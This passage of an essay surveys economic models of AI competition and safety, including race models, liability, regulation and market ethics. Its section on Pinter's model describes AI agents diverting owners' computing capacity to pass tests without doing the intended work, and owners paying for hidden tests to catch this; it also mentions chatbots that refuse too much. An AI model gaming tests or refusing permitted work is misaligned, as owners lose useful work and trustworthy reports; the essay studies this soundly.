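Tsoy's result compares what competing deployers do with the industry-profit optimum, so it doesn't imply that more competition leads to more safety. The next table shows who gains when one deployer's safety training cuts its cost by 0.01. It uses Tsoy's formulas for small changes in cost, with the same unit cost of 0.5. The figures are in ten-thousandths of M, before subtracting the cost of the training.

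| Market | Gain to that deployer | Gain to all deployers together | Gain to deployers and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deployers, products that don't compete | 25.0 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| Two deployers, substitutability 0.5 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 28.0 |
| Two deployers, substitutability 0.9 | 21.6 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Eight deployers, substitutability 0.5 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 10.7 |

As competition intensifies, a deployer's own gain from safety exceeds the industry's by a wider margin, because more of it comes from taking rivals' customers. But a deployer gains most when it has no competitors. If it shares the market, it sells fewer units and so benefits less from a saving on each one. Tsoy also finds that adding deployers always reduces the amount of safety each would pay for on its own.

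With two deployers, the incentive to invest never reaches the level that would be best for deployers and customers combined. When substitutability is 0.5, it takes eight deployers for the incentive to exceed that level, and the excess is slight. Past that level, further training costs more than it is worth to deployers and customers together, although customers still gain from the lower prices.

The model supports the claim that competing firms buy more safety than they would agree to buy as a group. It gives much less support to the claim that a regulator could make AI safer by splitting a market among more firms, at least where the deployers do the safety work themselves.

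### Why the provider may do too little

The provider's safety training helps every deployer. As the number of deployers grows, the provider does more of it, and may eventually do so much that deployers add none of their own. But the provider pays for the training before it negotiates fees, and each deployer then agrees to pay only part of what the training is worth to it. The provider therefore has less incentive to invest in safety than if it received the full value of the training.

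Suppose the provider gets half of the gain from each negotiation, charges a flat subscription, and 10,000 of its examples are worth 100 of a deployer's. It will then use only a quarter as many examples as would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the deployers still add some of their own. The deployers would all gain if they paid the provider to use more, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider and recover part of the cost by taxing the firms that benefit.

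When the provider does all the safety training itself, its fees depend on how much each deployer wants to get ahead of the others, so it can have an incentive to do too much rather than too little. In the market with eight deployers, a provider that gets half of the gains has an incentive to train about 1.7 times as strongly as would be best for the industry as a whole.

Tsoy's main model has only one provider, although an appendix briefly discusses several. The main model therefore can't settle whether Anthropic and OpenAI push each other towards more safety or less. A provider with rivals might lose deployers if its model caused too many accidents, which would strengthen the case that safety attracts customers, but it might also lose them if it released its model a month late. The main model also leaves out damage to the provider's own reputation, whereas Belfield's examples are all companies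 that released chatbots under their own names.

The model also covers only everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more data, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes. The model counts an accident only if the deployer suffers a loss, so it leaves out much of the harm to third parties that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, weakens companies' incentives to reduce risk.

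Another of Tsoy's assumptions, that extra safety data never makes the AI less useful, matters more for the argument that users dislike restrictions. In the model, the quantity a deployer tries to minimise reflects the balance between safety and usefulness, and more data only helps the deployer get closer to that balance. Tsoy suggests that firms could achieve this by mixing in data that preserves the AI's usefulness. But OpenAI's trouble keeping GPT-6.1 Astra within bounds suggests that the balance can be hard to find. Tsoy's model can't describe a company that trains its chatbot to refuse too much.

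### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

If providers do too little, a regulator might set a minimum level of safety for the finished product. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below what firms already choose has no effect, and a higher one raises safety but reduces profits. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that weak regulation can make products less safe. They model a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a field such as medicine or law. Both can improve the product's safety and performance, and they share the revenue.

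A simplified example with invented numbers, which ignores performance, illustrates their mechanism. The product's revenue equals its safety level, and the two firms split that revenue equally. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without any rule, each firm adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level is then 0.5, and each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

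Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 that the market already delivers. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever happens, so it adds no safety and collects half of the revenue, 0.2, which is more than it earned before. The specialist has to add the whole 0.4 at a cost of 0.16, which leaves it with 0.04. That is still better than dropping out, so it stays, and the rule reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

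Under a stronger rule that requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to bring the product to 1, each firm adds 0.5 and earns 0.25. Compared with no regulation, safety doubles and both firms earn a third more. Neither would add this much safety voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of what it adds but gets only half of the revenue.

Laufer and colleagues prove that weak rules can backfire in a broad class of cases in which costs rise with the square of the investment. Regulating only the developer never backfires. Their model differs from Tsoy's mainly in how the downstream firm responds when the upstream firm does less.

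Tsoy's deployer adds enough safety data to reach a target. If the target is worth 200 examples, it adds 100 when the provider supplies 100 and 150 when the provider supplies 50. A minimum below 200 has no effect because the deployer would reach 200 anyway. In the simplified case, the specialist instead adds 0.25 regardless of its starting point, so a developer that cuts back makes the final product less safe and loses revenue. The rule removes that penalty by requiring the specialist to make up the difference.

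In Tsoy's model, the provider has to accept a lower fee if deployers spend more on training, while in the other model the developer keeps a fixed share of revenue however much the specialist spends.

Which model fits better probably depends on the kind of safety. A travel agency can use its own records to teach a chatbot not to give legal advice, so it can make up for a careless provider. It is much less likely to be able to repair a general AI model that conceals what it has done. A rule that applied only to the agency would make the firm least able to fix such problems responsible for them.

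### When prices restrain the AI itself

Belfield and Tsoy both expect firms to suffer when their AI misbehaves. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices could also influence the AI's own choices. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* models AI agents that can divert their owners' computing capacity. Each agent seeks both profit for its firm and a score that its owner doesn't value, such as one earned by passing a performance test without doing the intended work.

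Pinter gives the example of an economy of software firms. If agents everywhere devote more capacity to passing tests, firms have less useful AI work for their engineers to build on, so they want to hire fewer engineers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. This gives an agent that cares about profit more reason to do useful work, which limits how much capacity it diverts to passing tests.

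This can work without customers noticing anything or firms choosing a safer AI model, but it depends on the agent caring about its firm's profit. Firms in the model can't switch AI providers, but Pinter suggests that being able to leave an AI model more prone to diversion could be another source of discipline.

The restraint weakens when diversion puts everyone at risk. Pinter assumes that the more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a shared disaster is to destroy part of every firm's output. For example, an agent might disrupt a software service that many firms rely on. The disaster reduces profits but not the agent's test score, so an agent that expects a disaster has less reason to do useful work. It then diverts more capacity, which makes the disaster more likely.

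This feedback can lead the same economy to very different outcomes. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, and agents might divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. At 3 per cent, the chance of disaster is roughly 14 per cent, so profit is still worth pursuing. At 87 per cent, disaster is almost certain, and agents expect only about 2 per cent of any profit to survive. In both cases their expectations prove correct. The middle outcome is fragile because a small error in expectations would tend to grow.

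To estimate realistic values, Pinter asked four large language models for figures and collected 12 sets of central assumptions. Each set led to a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity and a chance of disaster between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent over a year. This is weak evidence, since the low diversion mostly reflects what the language models assumed. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which implied chances of disaster of about 68 and 83 per cent.

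Owners in an extended version of the model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that only looks successful. Pinter finds that competing owners don't necessarily buy too little of it, even though some of the benefit goes to other firms. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work. The firms then compete harder for the same workers, which raises wages and leaves each owner with a smaller gain than it expected. Without the shared risk of disaster, people would be slightly better off if all firms cut verification a little. When that risk is included, lowering it may or may not justify spending more.

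Moving money from computing capacity to verification has a clearer benefit. If all firms shift a little from the amounts they chose for themselves, better control makes up for the smaller capacity, and useful output stays about the same. The agents divert less, so the chance of disaster falls and people are better off. But a single owner has no reason to make the change, because its current mix is already best for its own firm and almost all of the reduction in shared risk would go to others.

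## The case that competition drives safety below what society needs

People who fear a race to the bottom think that firms like those in Pinter's model neglect shared dangers much more when they are also competing to be first. In their view, a firm that releases before its rivals wins customers or capabilities that it can keep, while safety work uses time and computing power that could have gone toward an earlier release. If the product then causes a disaster, much of the harm falls on outsiders. So each firm cuts safety work because its rivals may, and all of them can end up worse off than if none had.

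Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this worry formally in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), developers in that model decide once how much safety to sacrifice for a better chance of finishing first. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* revisits the model and finds that a race is usually at least as dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning as when it helps less. News about rivals can make a race safer if firms learn they are far apart and compete less, or more dangerous if they learn they are close and cut corners to win.

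Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019, without a formal model, that competition drives safety below what society needs. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises their argument, all the companies spend less on safety than they would like, yet end up in about the same relative positions.

First-mover advantage is the lasting gain in customers, data or speed of development that comes from releasing before rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several possible sources. Users' prompts and corrections help a firm improve its model. A lab with better internal models can use them to build the next one faster. Customers also find it harder to leave once an AI agent has learned their habits and preferences.

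A race to the bottom can also hurt a product's own users when someone else pays for the product. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* cites advertising that tracks people's behaviour online. According to the UK competition authority, publishers and apps that refuse to use it earn around 70 per cent less, so those that respect privacy struggle to compete. AI companies that depend on advertising are likely to face the same pressure, according to the essay.

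### When more firms make the race riskier

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, including any that had stayed out of the race.

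An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this works. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety in the way that is best for itself, given what the others do. The first firm to reach AGI wins a prize worth 1, unless its AI causes a catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 1 instead. A firm's chance of arriving first is its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The chance that its AI causes a catastrophe is the share of its own resources it spends on speed, so a firm that spends a fifth on speed has a 20 per cent risk.

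| Number of firms | Share of resources each spends on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

With two firms, both would do better if they agreed to spend only 10 per cent on speed, since each would then expect to gain 0.35. But neither would keep to the agreement unless it could be enforced. With four firms, each expects to lose 0.09 from the race but stays in it. A firm that spent nothing on speed while its rivals carried on would expect to lose 0.27, because it would still suffer if a rival's AI failed. In Dziuda's words, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

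Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms race to achieve AGI even though they expect to lose. Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving it. They also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the critical size. In a market with few firms, they can also make AGI safer because firms can put more into both speed and safety, but past the critical size they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted computing power could therefore make a small group of firms less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving them enough support to pursue safety as well as new capabilities.

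Models disagree about whether merging AI companies would improve safety. In Polborn's *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, adding players makes everyone less reckless. The danger in that model comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless player alone determines how far the race can go. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies, competition encourages safety because firms win customers by being safer. Firms in the 2026 race model cannot do that.

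### Releasing now or waiting to learn

Choi and colleagues study when firms release AI products. Two firms each have a new product that might be unsafe, and there are two periods in which to sell it. A firm that releases in the first period learns by the end of that period whether the product is safe, and can withdraw it if not. A firm that waits can test its product instead. The tests never flag a safe product as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one.

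A firm selling a safe product alone earns 1 per period, and a firm selling an unsafe one alone pays a liability. If both firms sell, they split profits and losses equally. But a firm that released a safe product in the first period keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters in the second. The safety of the two products may also be correlated, because AI companies build their models in similar ways.

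The table applies the paper's formulas to two made-up cases. In both, the liability is 1 and the two periods count equally. In the case with accurate tests, each product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, the tests catch every unsafe product, the correlation is 0.5, and the first mover keeps 90 per cent of the market. In the case with weaker tests, each product has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, the tests catch three-quarters of unsafe products, the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market, and either both products are safe or neither is.

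| First-period choices | Firm's expected profit, accurate tests | Firm's expected profit, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms release | 0.237 | 0.100 |
| The firm releases, its rival waits | 0.317 | 0.040 |
| The firm waits, its rival releases | 0.156 | 0.160 |
| Both firms wait | 0.287 | 0.069 |

With accurate tests, a firm earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does. The result is a race to the bottom in which both release early and each gets 0.237, though each would get 0.287 if both waited. If the first mover kept only 80 per cent of the market, a firm would release early only if it expected its rival to, so both might rush or both might wait. Choi and colleagues attribute the rush in such cases to fear of missing out. If the first mover kept 60 per cent, both would wait.

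With weaker tests, each firm does best by waiting while its rival releases, because the rival's experience shows whether the waiting firm's product is safe. Neither firm wants to go first, so each earns 0.069, when each would have earned 0.100 if they had released together. Competition has made the firms more cautious than is good for their joint profits.

That extra caution may still be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that if a disaster would do great harm to society, the best outcome is usually for neither firm to release in the first period. Firms that wait to learn from each other could protect the public by accident.

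In a version of the model where liability equals one period's profit, racing is a problem mainly at moderate levels of risk. Once the chance that a product is unsafe exceeds one half, the typical distortion is waiting too long rather than rushing. Above about 73 per cent, no firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. A larger first-mover advantage makes racing more likely, as does greater similarity between the products where racing already occurs.

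The paper also finds that a single firm's choices match society's if its liability after a disaster is L = D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is what consumers gain from a safe product for every 1 the firm earns. If C is 3 and D is 20, the firm should pay 5. A firm that had to pay all 20 would be too cautious, because it would bear the whole harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit. Full liability worked in the invented table at the start because buyers there weighed their own losses against the price, whereas here the firm decides alone and ignores what its customers gain.

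With two firms, this liability is not enough, because it makes their joint interest match society's but each can still gain by releasing before the other. Choi and colleagues would also like to reduce first-mover advantages and the similarity of AI models, but they doubt that governments have good tools for either and suggest that direct rules on release may be necessary.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

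*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's single-lab model to three competing labs, keeping its 18-month scenario and assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each lab devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety and chooses how much of the rest to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 2.5.

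Gan asks how much a month's delay must cut the accumulated hazard before a lab will accept it. If the labs chose one pace together, they would accept a cut of 0.25 per cent, which just makes up for getting their money later. A racing lab demands 8.3 per cent. Of the increase, 0.5 percentage points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own research creates, and the other 7.5 come from the contest for the prize.

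| Situation | Share of computing power each lab spends on capability research | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule that maximises their joint value | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
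| The same, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

These figures show how the model behaves and are not forecasts. Gan assumed that three racing labs would spend 50 per cent on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The common rule also amounts to an almost complete halt in capability research. The labs can tolerate this in the model because computing power keeps doubling every six months and their calculations leave out income from customers.

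The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule disappears. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. In the milder scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent. The contest matters less in that scenario, and the harm that labs impose on one another explains more than half of the gap when the two orders are averaged.

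One careful lab doesn't achieve much in this model. If one of the three adopts the 0.06 per cent share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a surviving lab has without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up.

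Racing also weakens the effect of extra safety spending. In the model, if every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, racing labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent if the labs spent the same on safety but kept to a common pace. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can reduce the danger without slowing the race.

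If every lab released all its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would choose the slower, cooperative pace. In practice, releases come late and leave out a lot, and foreign rivals can read them too, as Gan acknowledges. The model also does not work well for some plausible futures. If the period lasted less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe were below about 12 per cent, the labs would not settle on 50 per cent, however strong the contest.

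### When rivals can slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Gan thinks a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But in Gan's model, labs choose one pace for the whole period and can't react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, so each can punish the other for racing.

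In one model, two firms develop AI while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Firms can develop faster than the threshold rises, but whenever the more advanced firm is above it, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's grows.

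Racing is tempting because it makes profits grow faster, even when both firms advance together. Whether it is worth the risk depends on the rate of disaster it brings, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number, the effective hazard. In one of their numerical examples, racing forever instead of keeping pace with safety would add 0.5 to the growth rate of both firms' profits. A firm that slowed down alone would give up growth of 1, because its rival would keep advancing and taking its business.

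If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is the better choice even for the two firms together, and they can't sustain a lasting slowdown. If it is above 1, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so constant racing by both can't last. Between 0.5 and 1, constant racing and a lasting slowdown are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

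The example has an effective hazard of 0.9. Two tied firms that keep pace with safety get a value of 0.400, compared with 0.345 if they race, so both prefer the slower path. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival intends to race regardless, the leader gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start. Restraint by one firm isn't enough here, although a believable promise from both would be.

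In this model, a more dangerous technology makes restraint easier because the danger threatens the firms themselves. The firms ignore losses to the public, so the risk of a disaster that would kill strangers but leave both companies in business does not slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms did count such losses.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion by assuming that whoever builds AGI first gains decisive power over everyone else. A player who expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system can't reduce the risk of catastrophe by waiting, so only the fear of coming second affects its decision. This seems to fit rival governments better than rival companies, since the paper includes military and geopolitical dominance among the rewards.

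Secrecy makes restraint harder. AI companies often have unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a firm can observe its rival's progress. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before the other reacts. If the effective hazard lies between the two limits and never rises above the upper one during a race, keeping pace works only if the delay is short enough. Outside evaluators with inside access, such as METR at Anthropic, might shorten the delay if rivals could learn from their reports how capable the unreleased models were.

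### When dearer computing power makes AI safer

A government that wanted to slow a race might raise the price of computing power, for example by taxing chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out when this would make AI safer. Firms in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win a contest, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts them all. With X_p for the computing power spent on performance and X_s for the amount spent on safety, the two equations are:

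performance = B × X_p^β

safety = A × X_s^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B are constants, and α and β determine how quickly safety and performance respond to more computing power. The safety-performance trade-off, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Safety is the odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent chance of avoiding one.

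Jensen and colleagues find that when firms are identical, a rise in the price of computing power makes AI safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and that a fall in price leads a firm to double its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the extra performance does more harm than the extra safety work does good. Safety drops from 4 to about 2.8, and the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80 to 74 per cent. If θ is 0.5, safety rises to about 4.8, and the chance rises to 83 per cent. A price rise has the opposite effects, so it improves safety only when the trade-off between safety and performance is steep.

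The paper also finds that subsidising one firm's computing power can make the race almost perfectly safe if the subsidy is so large that no other firm can compete. The favoured firm can then stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. A modest subsidy can make the race less safe, unless the trade-off between safety and performance is mild. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that a few well-resourced firms may be safer than many poor ones, but a government would have to choose the winner.

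### An experiment with a simulated race

Few researchers have tested any of this on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online participants and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. Each round, they chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the company forward one step. An unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied.

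Unsafe choices put a participant's own earnings at risk. Anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In a nine-round race with a 90 per cent maximum, each unsafe round added 10 percentage points.

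Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected participants to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't. They added the 10 per cent group later.

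The main findings come from an exploratory analysis, done after the fact, of 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For someone who had just chosen safely and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Participants whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

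The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both members of a pair had just chosen safely, participants who were further behind chose unsafe development more often, but this association was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed.

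The experiment can't show that competition makes people less safe, because it varied only the maximum risk and had no group without a rival. Participants also risked only their own earnings, so the experiment leaves out harm to others, which is central to the pessimists' case. Each choice depended on everything that had happened before, so a link between one player's unsafe choice and the other's next move needn't be causal. The results do fit the idea that people match a rival's risk-taking, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do when they expect a race.

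### Whether the trade-off and the prize are that large

The race models' results are pessimistic partly because the models assume that being safer means moving more slowly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give firms a limited budget, so anything they spend on safety is unavailable for speed. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms are careful mainly by waiting. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't improve safety themselves, and labs in Gan's model can't choose their safety spending. No firm in any of these models wins customers because its product is safer.

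Jensen and colleagues allow for this. In their equations θ can be small or even negative, which they suggest happens when buyers won't accept an unsafe product. Firms then keep safety high even when they are evenly matched. Their example is the self-driving car, since few people would buy one that drove well but not safely. Training an AI agent to report truthfully what it has done is probably a similar case.

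*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its author expects fierce competition to lead firms to invest a lot in preventing many types of accident, and notes that this spending is hard to separate from improving the product. But the author thinks the leading companies neglect research into catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and cites reports of firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. So the race models fit best where a safety measure uses scarce chips or delays a release, and mostly benefits people who aren't customers.

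The prize for being first may also be smaller than the economic models assume. Many customers can switch easily, and open-weight models follow close behind the best closed ones. Anthropic's dependence on its newest models suggests that customers prefer a recent model to one that was released first. A firm that releases a month late loses a month of sales but can win the customers back. If the first mover kept only slightly more than half of the market, the firms with accurate tests in Choi and colleagues' model would have no reason to rush.

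A smaller prize for speed makes a large difference in Gan's model too. When arriving early counts for half as much, the three labs cut capability research to 8 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. Even with no prize for speed, each lab would still ignore most of the danger it created for the others. In the milder scenario, the chance of catastrophe would then be about 10 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent under a common rule.

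Today's market may be a poor guide to what a firm would gain by winning, however, because the race models are mostly about AI that doesn't exist yet. If a lab's best AI systems speed up its own research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Nobody knows whether that will happen, but executives' belief that it will may be enough to cause a race. A firm that expects its rival to rush can have good reason to rush as well, even if both would rather wait and the advantage of being first is too small by itself to start a race.

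## The case that competition changes ethical conduct less than owners' and buyers' preferences do

Firms in the race models cut safety because a rival will get ahead if they don't. People in other industries give a similar excuse. An arms maker might say that another supplier would sell to a dictator if it didn't, and a farmer might say that if he stopped keeping animals in cages, shops would import cheaper and crueller meat. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) ask in *The Morality of Markets* whether stronger competition makes people more likely to act on this excuse. Their "irrelevance result" is that, under fairly ordinary conditions, it makes no difference, and how well a firm behaves depends on what its owners, staff, investors and customers care about.

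The excuse "if I don't, someone else will" rests on three premises. First, suppliers have moral concerns but would lose customers by acting on them. Second, suppliers judge conduct by its consequences, so it matters to them that the harm would happen anyway. Third, customers prefer a supplier that behaves badly. Dewatripont and Tirole keep the first two premises but allow customers to have different preferences.

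Dewatripont and Tirole call customers ethical if they buy more when a firm behaves better, like people who choose fair-trade coffee. Indifferent customers buy the same amount either way, perhaps because they can't see what the firm does. Others buy less when a firm behaves better, for three possible reasons that could all arise with AI. The harm may fall on someone else, as when a fraudster wants a chatbot that will write scam messages. Customers may give in to an impulse they later regret, like a user who prefers a companion app that keeps them talking all night. Or the firm may have misled them, for example by overstating how accurate its product is.

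An AI company probably has all these kinds of customers at once. The same business may pay more for an agent that reports honestly on its work and object to one that refuses to touch certain files.

### Why the strength of competition drops out

In the model, a firm chooses a price p and an ethical level a. Each sale costs the firm c(a) to supply. Customers respond to a net price of p + φ(a), where φ(a) is the money value of their dislike of the firm's restrictions. If they like ethical conduct, φ falls as a rises. The owner cares about profit and, with a weight of α, about the good the firm does on each sale, W(a).

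owner's gain per sale = p − c(a) + αW(a)

Since p equals the net price minus φ(a), this is the same as:

owner's gain per sale = net price + [αW(a) − φ(a) − c(a)]

Sales depend only on the net price, so at any net price the best ethical level is the one that maximizes the part in square brackets. That part doesn't depend on how readily customers leave, so competition changes the net price but not the ethical level.

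For an invented example, let αW(a) be 6√a, and let φ(a) and c(a) both equal a. The expression in brackets is then 6√a − 2a, which is 4 when a is 1, 4.5 when a is 2.25, and 4 when a is 4. The owner chooses 2.25, which maximizes it. Raising a from 2.25 to 4 would cost the firm and its customer 3.5 in total, and the owner values the improvement at only 3.

A firm doesn't cut corners just because its customers are quick to leave. It loses more customers by behaving well, but it loses less money on each of them because competition has already pushed down its profit margin. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the reduced-stakes effect.

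The table shows how the two effects cancel out. Each of several identical firms has 1,000 customers and an ethical level of 2.25. Owners care about harm across the whole industry, as in the paper's main version, so losing a customer to an equally ethical rival affects only the firm's profit.

| | Mild competition | Intense competition |
|---|---|---|
| Customers lost if the net price rises by 1 | 100 | 500 |
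| Most profitable margin on each sale | 10 | 2 |
| Price | 12.25 | 4.25 |
| **If one firm raises its ethical level by 0.1 and keeps its price** | | |
| Customers lost | 10 | 50 |
| Profit lost with those customers | 100 | 100 |
| Extra cost of serving everyone else | about 100 | about 100 |
| Value the owner puts on the reduced harm | about 200 | about 200 |

The gain equals the loss in both columns, so neither firm has a reason to change.

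Preferences matter much more than competition. If the owner in the example cared half as much about harm, the ethical level would fall from 2.25 to 0.56. If customers stopped minding the restrictions, it would rise to 9. The preferences of staff and investors also matter. Engineers who accept lower pay to work at a more careful company lower the company's cost of being careful. Managers' pay has an effect too, because a manager who receives a tenth of the profit behaves like an owner with ten times the manager's moral concern.

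Dewatripont and Tirole find that the result also holds if firms compete on quantity instead of price, collude quietly, or sell to customers who must search for offers. But it doesn't show that firms behave well, and Ponthière and Stevens (2024) point out in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* that it doesn't establish how ethical a market ought to be. Owners who care only about profit will behave badly however many rivals they have if their customers don't care about ethics either. Ponthière and Stevens also think that people show less moral concern when they shop than they feel. If so, firms behave worse than their customers would like, whether competition is weak or strong.

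### When prices can't move

The reduced-stakes effect occurs only if prices can fall. In some countries, regulators fix prices for services such as taxis and notaries. A firm that can't lower its price can attract customers only by changing its conduct.

If a regulator holds the price at 12.25 in the table's example while customers become as mobile as in the right-hand column, the margin stays at 10. A firm that lowers its ethical level by 0.1 then gains 50 customers, worth 500 in profit, and saves about 100 in costs. The extra harm bothers its owner only as much as losing about 200 in profit would. Every firm does the same, so the ethical level drops from 2.25 to about 0.18 and no firm ends up with more customers than it had at the start.

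If customers like ethical conduct and the price is fixed, firms try to win customers by behaving better, and they try harder when customers switch firms more readily.

### When buyers can judge only the whole industry

The result also assumes that customers can tell one firm's conduct from another's, or at least that conduct sometimes comes to light. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) assume instead that customers know only how the industry behaves on average. They mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where one company's misconduct damaged the reputation of others. A firm that behaves better then pays the whole cost but gets only a share of the credit, and that share shrinks as more firms enter the market.

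In a variation of the earlier example, customers like ethical conduct, so φ is minus the industry's average level of it, and each extra unit of a costs the firm 2. A monopolist chooses a level of 9, each of two firms chooses 4, and the level approaches 2.25 as the number of firms grows. If customers dislike ethical conduct, the same mechanism makes competition improve it, because a firm that cuts corners gets only a share of the reward.

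Anthropic's warning that an accident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry suggests that something similar happens in AI. The effect is probably strongest for the safety of training and testing, which customers can't judge without outside audits.

### When the careful firm can't break even

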